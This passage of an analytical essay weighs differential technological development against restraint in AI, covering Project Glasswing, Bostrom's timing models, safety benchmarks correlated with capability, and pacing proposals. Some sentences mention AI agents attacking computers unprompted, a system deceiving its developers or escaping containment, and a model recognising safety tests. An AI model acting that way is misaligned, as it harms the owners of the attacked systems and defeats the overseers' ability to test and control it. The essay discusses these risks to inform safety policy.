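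VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes and called the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen points out that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, whereas 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is fairer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May, and those of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five "confirmed" flaws and found that only one was real and that its severity was low.

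VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company. This could mean that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time, so it is weak evidence about whether the programme worked. In late October, a wave of critical flaws emerged in other widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. It came a little over six months after the programme began, about when one would expect the lead to run out. Nobody knows how much worse the autumn would have been without the programme.

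The slowest step was checking reports and writing patches, which people had to do. A separate Anthropic tool running on a less capable public model helped businesses patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, over 20 times the open-source total at the time. Those businesses were repairing their own code with paid staff, while open-source projects depend largely on volunteers. Money to hire more people would have helped the volunteers more than a few more months of early access.

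## Whether protective technologies can be told from dangerous ones

Differential technological development requires knowing which technologies protect people. This is hard to tell when attackers and defenders want the same technology, as they did with the model in Project Glasswing. Superintelligence is even harder to classify, because Bostrom counted it as both a danger and a protection.

### Superintelligence as a protection

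In 2002, Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct. In the same paper, he listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth speeding up. He reasoned that people will have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that once they have it they can use it against other risks. It could advise governments and speed up the design of defences against replicators. Getting nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

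Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk of existential disaster, and that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk if it comes first but only 5% if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is then about 67% (0.70 × 0.95) if superintelligence comes first and 56% (0.80 × 0.70) if nanotechnology does. These figures support Bostrom's view that superintelligence should come first, but changing a single assumption can reverse the result.

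| What changes | Superintelligence first | Nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% |
| Extra years of preparation cut the risk of superintelligence to 10% | 67% | 72% |
| Superintelligence raises the risk of nanotechnology to 30% | 49% | 56% |
| Nanotechnology opens a safer route to superintelligence, with a 15% risk | 67% | 68% |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | – | 80% |

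If nanotechnology comes first, people have more time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. The two orders are equally risky if the extra time cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30% to about 17%. If it cuts the risk further, nanotechnology should come first. Bostrom, who puts superintelligence first, therefore has to assume that a few more years of research would not help very much.

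Nielsen questions the assumption that superintelligence would make nanotechnology safer. He points out that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Bostrom himself allowed an exception for uploading, or brain emulation. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so if uploading is a safer route to superintelligence than AI, nanotechnology might have to come first.

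The last row of the table matters most for the dispute over restraint. If people could do without superintelligence, they would face only the 20% risk from nanotechnology, which is lower than the risk from the superintelligence meant to protect against it. Building superintelligence would still be worthwhile if it removed enough other dangers, but in this example those would have to add up to about 17%.

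*Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's argument that dangers other than AI are larger than Bostrom thought. Astronomers can see an enormous number of stars but no sign that anyone has spread among them, so some step between a lifeless star system and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. AI is probably not what stops civilisations from spreading, because an AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would be as visible as they would have been. If the hard step is still ahead of humanity, it is therefore probably some other danger that comes before advanced AI. This is weak evidence, because the hard step may have been the origin of life, and because an AI could kill its makers without spreading through space.

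*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a similar trade-off within AI development. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people for longer to the models at each level, which have repeated chances to do harm. The delay is valuable only if people use the time for safety research. In the paper's reference case, developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. They could do more safety research without delaying any new capability by serving fewer customers.

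Nielsen suspects that few people now regard work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders how much of this change is fashion, since around 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and today the reverse is true. Still, he increasingly thinks it plausible that people will need superintelligence to build defences.

Bostrom (2026) makes a newer argument for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In this argument, superintelligence protects people from ordinary death rather than from nanotechnology. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree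 about whether superintelligence is protective or dangerous if one takes a person-affecting view and the other an impersonal one.

### Five more disputed technologies

Nielsen gives five other examples of technologies that are hard to classify.

| Technology | Why it might protect people | Why it might endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and strike back | They deter others from attacking | They can devastate a country, and their owner might use them first |
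| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | It makes a first strike safer for its owner |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with superintelligent machines | They might give companies or governments power over people's minds |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An army could vaccinate itself and then spread the disease |
| Geoengineering | It could limit global warming | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon, or let one person alter the climate |

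A purely defensive device can encourage an attack. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival attacks with everything, 900 warheads get through, so the shield is almost useless. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the shield can stop the remaining 100.

Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, though he can imagine exceptions. Well-informed people disagree more about brain-computer interfaces. Some tell him these are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Bostrom wanted to promote surveillance, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very carefully.

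These disagreements make him doubt whether differential technological development is defined well enough to be useful. He thinks existing technologies are often fairly easy to classify, and gives fire-resistant building materials as a clearly protective example. But the term is meant to help people judge the distant effects of new technologies, which are the hardest to classify. Funders already pay for work under this label, so a mistake could create the problems they hope to prevent.

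Even technologies that seem easy to classify as protective can prove harmful. Builders used insulation containing the flame retardant HBCD for decades. In 2013 governments agreed to phase it out because it is toxic and accumulates in animals. CFCs are a more serious example. Refrigerator makers adopted them as a safer replacement for toxic gases such as ammonia. A sensible panel around 1930 would have called CFCs protective, and chemists did not discover the threat to the ozone layer until more than 40 years later.

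Nielsen considers giving up on long-range classification and dealing with problems as they become imminent. That would have been reasonable for CFCs, since the ozone layer is recovering, but it would not work for replicators, which might do irreparable damage before anyone could respond.

### Judging uses, dates and assessors

One reply to Nielsen is that people can classify particular uses instead of whole technologies. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that "unmixed blessings are hard to come by", since criminals can use hammers to crush skulls. When he later warned about geoengineering, he meant only forms that would let individuals make drastic changes on their own. Nielsen similarly asks who will own brain-computer interfaces, how secure they will be, and whether open-source versions will exist. A funder could support a secure interface that its user controls but not one that a company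 controls.

Protective work is harder to tell from dangerous work in basic science. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can serve both good and bad ends. His example is Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, so the model is very bad at designing viruses that infect humans. Further training could probably remove that limit, and researchers would have a good reason to do so, because gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system. A funder who supports that research would also be supporting the knowledge needed to design harmful viruses.

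Technology is easier to identify as protective when it acts close to the point of harm. Nielsen compares biological defence to fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. Societies limit the harm from fire with better materials, alarms and building codes rather than by trying to make safe matches. Cleaning the air in buildings would similarly protect people from many pathogens without spreading knowledge of how to make one.

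The danger of research also depends on when it is done. A detailed study of how a virus spreads is more dangerous before there is a vaccine than afterwards, so a funder might postpone the study rather than reject it.

Nielsen recommends that independent assessors with different backgrounds classify each line of work and regularly review their classifications. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, half protective and half dangerous, and an assessor classifies 70% of each kind correctly. If the funder supports every proposal classified as protective, it will fund 35 protective projects and 15 dangerous ones. This does more good than harm if a dangerous project does as much harm as a protective one does good. If a dangerous project does ten times as much harm, the funder would do better to support nothing unless the assessor is right at least 91% of the time.

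If each assessor is right 70% of the time, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. These figures hold only if the assessors make their mistakes independently. Eleven experts in 2002 might all have been preoccupied with nanotechnology, and adding more experts with the same preoccupation would not have helped. This is a good reason to prefer diverse assessors to numerous ones.

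Reconsidering a decision helps only if someone has learned something relevant since it was made. A panel that reviewed CFCs every five years from 1930 would have approved them nine times before the 1974 warning. Nielsen also suggests prediction markets and historical studies of technologies that had surprising effects. The historical studies seem more promising, because bets on effects that take half a century to appear are hard to settle.

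### Coupling

Even when people classify a technology correctly, the research behind it may speed up a dangerous one. Bostrom calls such technologies coupled.

If people bring a defence forward by g years, and each of those years also brings the danger forward by c years, the dangerous period shrinks by g × (1 − c) years. If c is 1, the period stays the same length, and if c is more than 1, defensive research makes it longer. In the earlier example of a ten-year dangerous period with a 3% risk each year, bringing the defence forward by four years raises the chance of survival from 74% to 83% if c is 0, but only to 78% if c is one-half.

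Coupling also harms other defensive projects. If the danger arrives two years earlier, everyone else has two fewer years to prepare for it, whether or not they were involved in the research.

The coupling between technologies may also be a matter of chance. Bostrom's main example is brain emulation, because research on it could produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he predicted that it probably would. He also expected that even if emulation succeeded, people would still face a second transition, from emulations to AI.

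In a hypothetical case, going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Developing whole brain emulation first carries a 5% risk, followed by a 12% risk when AI arrives, so the chance of surviving both is about 84%, compared with 80% for going straight to AI. But if emulation research produces neuromorphic AI instead, the risk is 30%. Pursuing emulation is then worthwhile only if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI is below about 26%, and Bostrom thought that outcome probable.

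People can sometimes loosen the coupling between two technologies, so that progress on one does less to advance the other. Daniel Eth argues that nanoscale probes for recording from brains could favour brain emulation over neuromorphic AI. If Eth is right, a funder who wants emulation should pay for better probes before general research on how brains compute.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies a similar idea to a fund for AI alignment, some of whose money ends up advancing capabilities. In its model, the fund must keep this leakage below a critical level, which is higher if dangerous systems are far off and lower if a lot of safety work remains. The paper proposes that the fund support only projects whose measured leakage is well below the critical level, but leakage is difficult to measure.

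### Safety research that makes AI more capable

The proposed measure comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether tests of AI safety measure safety or only general ability. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on tests that researchers use to study safety. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

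| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help someone make weapons | −81% to −88% |

If a safety score rises with capability, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. A negative correlation between the two means that the problem got worse as models became more capable, so developers could not expect to solve it just by making models larger.

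But these correlations do not measure leakage. Richer countries tend to have both faster trains and better hospitals, but building a hospital doesn't make the trains faster. In the same way, a safety score may rise with capability even if research to improve that score has no effect on capability. A project with a low correlation could also produce a method that capability researchers find useful. A fund that followed the proposed rule might therefore reject harmless work and pay for harmful work.

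The result also depends on how researchers score a test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation between R-Judge scores and scores on a general knowledge test was 71% when safe and unsafe records counted equally, but 16% when only the safe ones counted. They also found that a program always answering "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score.

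In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests of the same safety property often ranked the models differently. The rankings on one popular bias test were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A funder should therefore not classify a project as protective or dangerous by its effect on a single score.

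Particular techniques provide better evidence. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that much alignment work, though well intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He gives two examples in *Which Future?*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs, and Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles. Both make a model less likely to misbehave, but they also make it do what customers want, so companies would pay for them anyway.

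An OpenAI experiment from 2022 supports him on human feedback. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training made the model much more useful but slightly lowered its scores on some standard tests, so it did not simply make the model cleverer. Still, a more useful model brings in customers, and companies can spend the money they earn on building stronger models.

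It is harder to say how much this sped up AI development. Companies had a strong commercial reason to develop something similar, so safety researchers may have brought the technique forward by only a year or two. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop it, published a defence of the work in 2023 that Nielsen found thoughtful but unconvincing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to care about even small accelerations. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it.

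Other safety work seems less closely tied to capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from greater capability alone. This is evidence that targeted work can add safety, though the training may also have affected capability.

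Alignment can also increase danger without making a model more capable, because a model that reliably obeys its user will also obey a malicious one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this effect as an open empirical question and suggests that robustness research may reduce it. Work on resisting jailbreaks is a plausible example, since it helps a model refuse malicious users, and Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were not better at resisting jailbreaks. *Misalignment or misuse?* also proposes that researchers include a short assessment of possible misuse whenever they publish an alignment technique. These assessments would be useful, but they would not replace the outside assessors that Nielsen wants, because researchers are not independent judges of their own work.

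### Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which uses hard maths problems about regular grids of points to make codes that should resist quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model found the results. According to *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The same research programme therefore helped both attackers and defenders.

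The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, one such algorithm might need 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for an exponential one. An attack can therefore be a great theoretical advance and still be too slow to use. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found that this one does not break the two main US lattice-based standards. The group expected the attack to improve, but still advised people to keep moving to the new codes.

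Nobody could have sorted these papers into protective and dangerous before the research began. Cryptographers learn whether a code is secure by trying to break it, without knowing in advance whether they will find an attack or a proof that some kinds of attack must fail. Judging a project by its intended use does not help when the same question can lead to either result.

The attack itself may be protective because it was discovered early. It needs a powerful quantum computer, which nobody is known to have, so designers have time to change any code it threatens. The same discovery would be far more dangerous if it came after such computers existed and everyone depended on the codes.

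Anthropic and OpenAI have treated other discoveries differently. They told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography and said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished the lattice papers from unpublished discoveries about codes now in use. It makes sense to publish an attack that nobody can yet carry out and to withhold one that criminals could use immediately, at least until people have replaced the vulnerable code.

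Choosing what to publish is easier than choosing what to discover, but limiting publication does not satisfy everyone. The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

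## Whether faster protection can take the place of restraint

In the earlier example of a weapon and its defence, delaying the weapon by a year added as much safety as getting the defence a year sooner. Anyone who wants to rely on acceleration or restraint alone therefore has to show that the other has drawbacks that are too great or won't work.

Some restraint can be worthwhile even if it costs more than acceleration, because each further year of acceleration tends to cost more than the last. The first year may take only a few grants, while the tenth may need discoveries that nobody can produce on demand. Suppose a weapon would arrive ten years before the defence against it, that hastening the defence by a years costs a² units, and that delaying the weapon by d years costs 4d². Closing the gap by acceleration alone costs 100 units. Hastening the defence by eight years and delaying the weapon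 by two costs 64 + 16 = 80, even though delay costs four times as much as acceleration for the same number of years.

Acceleration alone has the lower total cost if restraint also has a fixed cost of more than 20 units, which governments must incur before they gain any delay. That fixed cost could include an inspectorate that watches every large computing centre and the danger that whoever controls the inspectorate will abuse it. Restraint alone makes sense if there is no defence to speed up.

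Superintelligence is mainly what Bostrom called a step risk, so safety depends on how much useful work researchers finish before somebody first runs it. Ten years of research at double speed produces as much work as twenty years at normal speed, unless some of the work must wait for earlier results or for machines that don't exist yet.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the best-known programme for acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the d also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that the essay combines ideas often thought to conflict, and is not simply a call to stop, slow down or go faster.

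Buterin wants to speed up four kinds of protection:

- **Large-scale physical defence**, such as better fortifications and satellite internet that keeps working in a war.
- **Defence against disease**, such as faster vaccine development and cleaner indoor air.
- **Cyber defence**, such as software that is harder to break into.
- **Information defence**, meaning tools that help people judge what is true.

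The best argument for this programme is that it does not need a central authority. Clean air protects people from a pathogen whoever released it, and nobody has to decide in advance who is dangerous. Bostrom's controls on nanotechnology required a group of countries strong enough to coerce the rest. Buterin worries about that kind of power as well as the technology. He also doubted in 2023 that anything less than a world government could stop every small group from working on AI, so he expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually.

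Vitalik Buterin's view on slowing AI has changed. He rejected slowing or pausing it in a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris). In January 2025, his *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* described a pause he would support if liability for AI's harms proved too weak. Governments would be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed an authorisation each week. According to the news site Bitcoinist, he thought this would be hard to evade because nobody could authorise one device without authorising all the others.

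Even Buterin, the leading advocate of defensive acceleration, wants to keep the option of a pause. But the chips must contain the mechanism before the emergency begins, so governments would have to agree on it while they still hoped never to use it. Buterin conceded that persuading them would be hard.

### Pauses and bans

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks they were right to continue, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety researchers could not have used the time well because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently or deceive people. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable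 point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the six months to write rules. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

Yudkowsky and Soares want much more than six months. Bostrom summarises their 2025 book as calling for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it, and on research into better algorithms. Their case is strongest if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and the first failure would kill everyone, because nobody could then deploy a defence after the machine arrived. Faster safety research would help only if it succeeded before launch and people could tell that it had.

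The treaty they propose has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. Their ban is therefore also a plan to put human enhancement ahead of AI. It would have to last at least twenty or thirty years for the geniuses to grow up. American utilities went about that long without ordering a reactor, but demand for reactors was weaker than demand for AI is now.

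In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely.

### Pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that governments could slow AI later if they needed to. The letter treats slowing AI as a problem people can work on, whereas writers before 2015 had mostly assumed that nobody could do it.

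Amodei's September essay took up the same phrase. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers without being asked to. He feared a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

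*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a speed limit on self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a much stronger model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

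Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. The company is therefore slowing model development and speeding up safety work, as Bostrom recommended in his 2002 definition.

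| Proposal | What it would slow | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Buterin's reserve measure | 90–99% of the world's computing power | One or two years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, its computing centres and research on algorithms | No fixed end |
| Statement of October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
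| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much stronger model to improve its successors | 60–90 days at first |
| Anthropic's own rule | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days |

A 90-day wait delays the next model by less than 90 days, because people and older models keep working. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays progress by w × (1 − 1/s) days. For a 90-day wait, the delay is about 8 days if the model speeds up research by 10%, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore delays progress most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks it is most dangerous.

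In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated how much time Anthropic's own 14-day rule would gain. He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days, well short of the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. The proposed law could plausibly gain him about that much time, since waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months on the same assumptions.

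Häggström says Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks this is indefensible, since anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. Alexander opposes SURA as the main strategy but still supports a global pause, and Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

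Buterin joined this dispute in November 2026 by criticising a plan in which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expected the plan to make those laboratories distrust one another. He preferred spreading defences widely, along with the international oversight that EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes. Häggström counts Buterin's essay as an argument for stopping unilaterally. If that is right, Buterin's position has changed considerably since 2024.

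Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves could protect the leader. A legal waiting period would be less likely to do so, since it would bind whichever company had just built the strongest model, but it may be a long way off. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

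Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei offers more assertion than argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, a delay of a few months at each step may be enough, but otherwise the delay only postpones the disaster.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence is the most detailed argument against a long delay, but it considers only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07% a year, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, their expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years unless x exceeds about 97%.

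The result depends mainly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting has a cost, because about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. By his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

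(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's death rate (1/40), m₁ is the later one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, compounded continuously. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level. The table gives some examples.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
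|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people should usually launch at once. When it is very fast, they don't need to wait long. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace.

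The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. By the same formula, someone with 5 years left to live should accept a risk of 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch.

He then assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once the finished system exists, because researchers can test it and use it in their work. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, and fairly fast progress another year or so. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

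This reverses part of his 2002 proposal, since people would hurry to develop the dangerous technology to finish the protection against it. An early delay would postpone the danger and the defence equally, while a pause just before deployment would shorten the dangerous period. The plan depends on developers safely containing the system while they study it. If it could deceive them or escape, the danger would begin as soon as the system existed, before the pause could help.

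Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it would end when a competitor caught up, though he puts current leads at only a few months. Governments could enforce a longer pause, but he lists several ways this could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security might push the work into military programmes, or a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.

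Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, for later work. A footnote cites his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best on that view. The choice of view greatly affects how long to wait. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People who care only about their own life expectancy should wait 9 years and accept a 19% risk. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, people who care only about humanity's survival, as under maxipok, should wait about 38 years and launch at a risk of about 1%.

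### Häggström's objections

Bostrom's paper says that it considers only existing people. Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause" in *Full speed ahead!* He expects Bostrom to disown the reckless policy while others use the paper to support it, and thinks Bostrom should answer for his choice of what to study first. The accusation is partly unfair, because the paper's subtitle mentions existing people and Bostrom says the analysis does not imply any particular policy. But people repeat slogans more often than the qualifications that come with them, and "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like policy advice.

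Another objection is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what else they want. Häggström is alive now and cares about future generations, but Bostrom does not count that concern. If the average person thought the end of humanity was as bad as losing a further 1,400 years of life, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%. If they thought it was ten times as bad as that, the threshold would fall to about 9%. This objection is more serious than the one about deniability, because a person-affecting view allows people to care about what happens after they die.

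Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. A supporter of haste could reply that the 170,000 people who die each day have not consented to a delay either. But there is good reason to demand more consent for launching than for waiting, because a majority that chose to wait could change its mind the next year, and nobody could reverse an extinction. Even so, somebody with five years to live might die during the delay.

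### Evidence that would move each side

The case for defensive acceleration is stronger if defenders can keep up once they have money and early access to AI models. Project Glasswing has not been encouraging so far, because reports of flaws in open-source software piled up faster than maintainers could patch them. If well-paid teams with the best models also fell behind, Buterin would have more reason to want the pause he proposes as a fallback. The risk of cyberattacks would be a weaker reason to slow AI if hiring more people cleared the backlog.

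Yudkowsky and Soares would need evidence that safety methods keep working as AI becomes more capable. Researchers could publish a prediction of how the next generation of models will behave under a given method, then check it. Success over several generations would be evidence against near-certain doom, although the step to superintelligence might still be different. Evidence that countries could hide large AI projects from inspectors would weaken the case for a ban, no matter how high the risk is.

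Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. The evaluators inside the company could help test that belief. The 18,000 security fixes suggest that developers can make use of extra time, but fixing a computer network is different from making a model trustworthy. Longer delays would be worth having if evaluators found that misbehaviour became rarer during each one. Otherwise, Amodei would have to consider stopping altogether.

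Bostrom argues that a treatment for ageing would greatly reduce the risk of dying while waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he says, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

Safety tests could also change his answer. In his model, the probability that a system fails a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the tests are independent and the system stays the same, a system with an 80% risk has only a 0.03% chance of passing five in a row. The chance is 33% for a system with a 20% risk and 59% for one with a 10% risk. Five passes would almost rule out an 80% risk, but they wouldn't show whether the risk was 10% or 20%. People who wanted the risk down to 1% would need about 14 straight passes before the results favoured a 1% risk over a 20% risk by twenty to one.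 Even those passes would mean little if the system could recognise a test.
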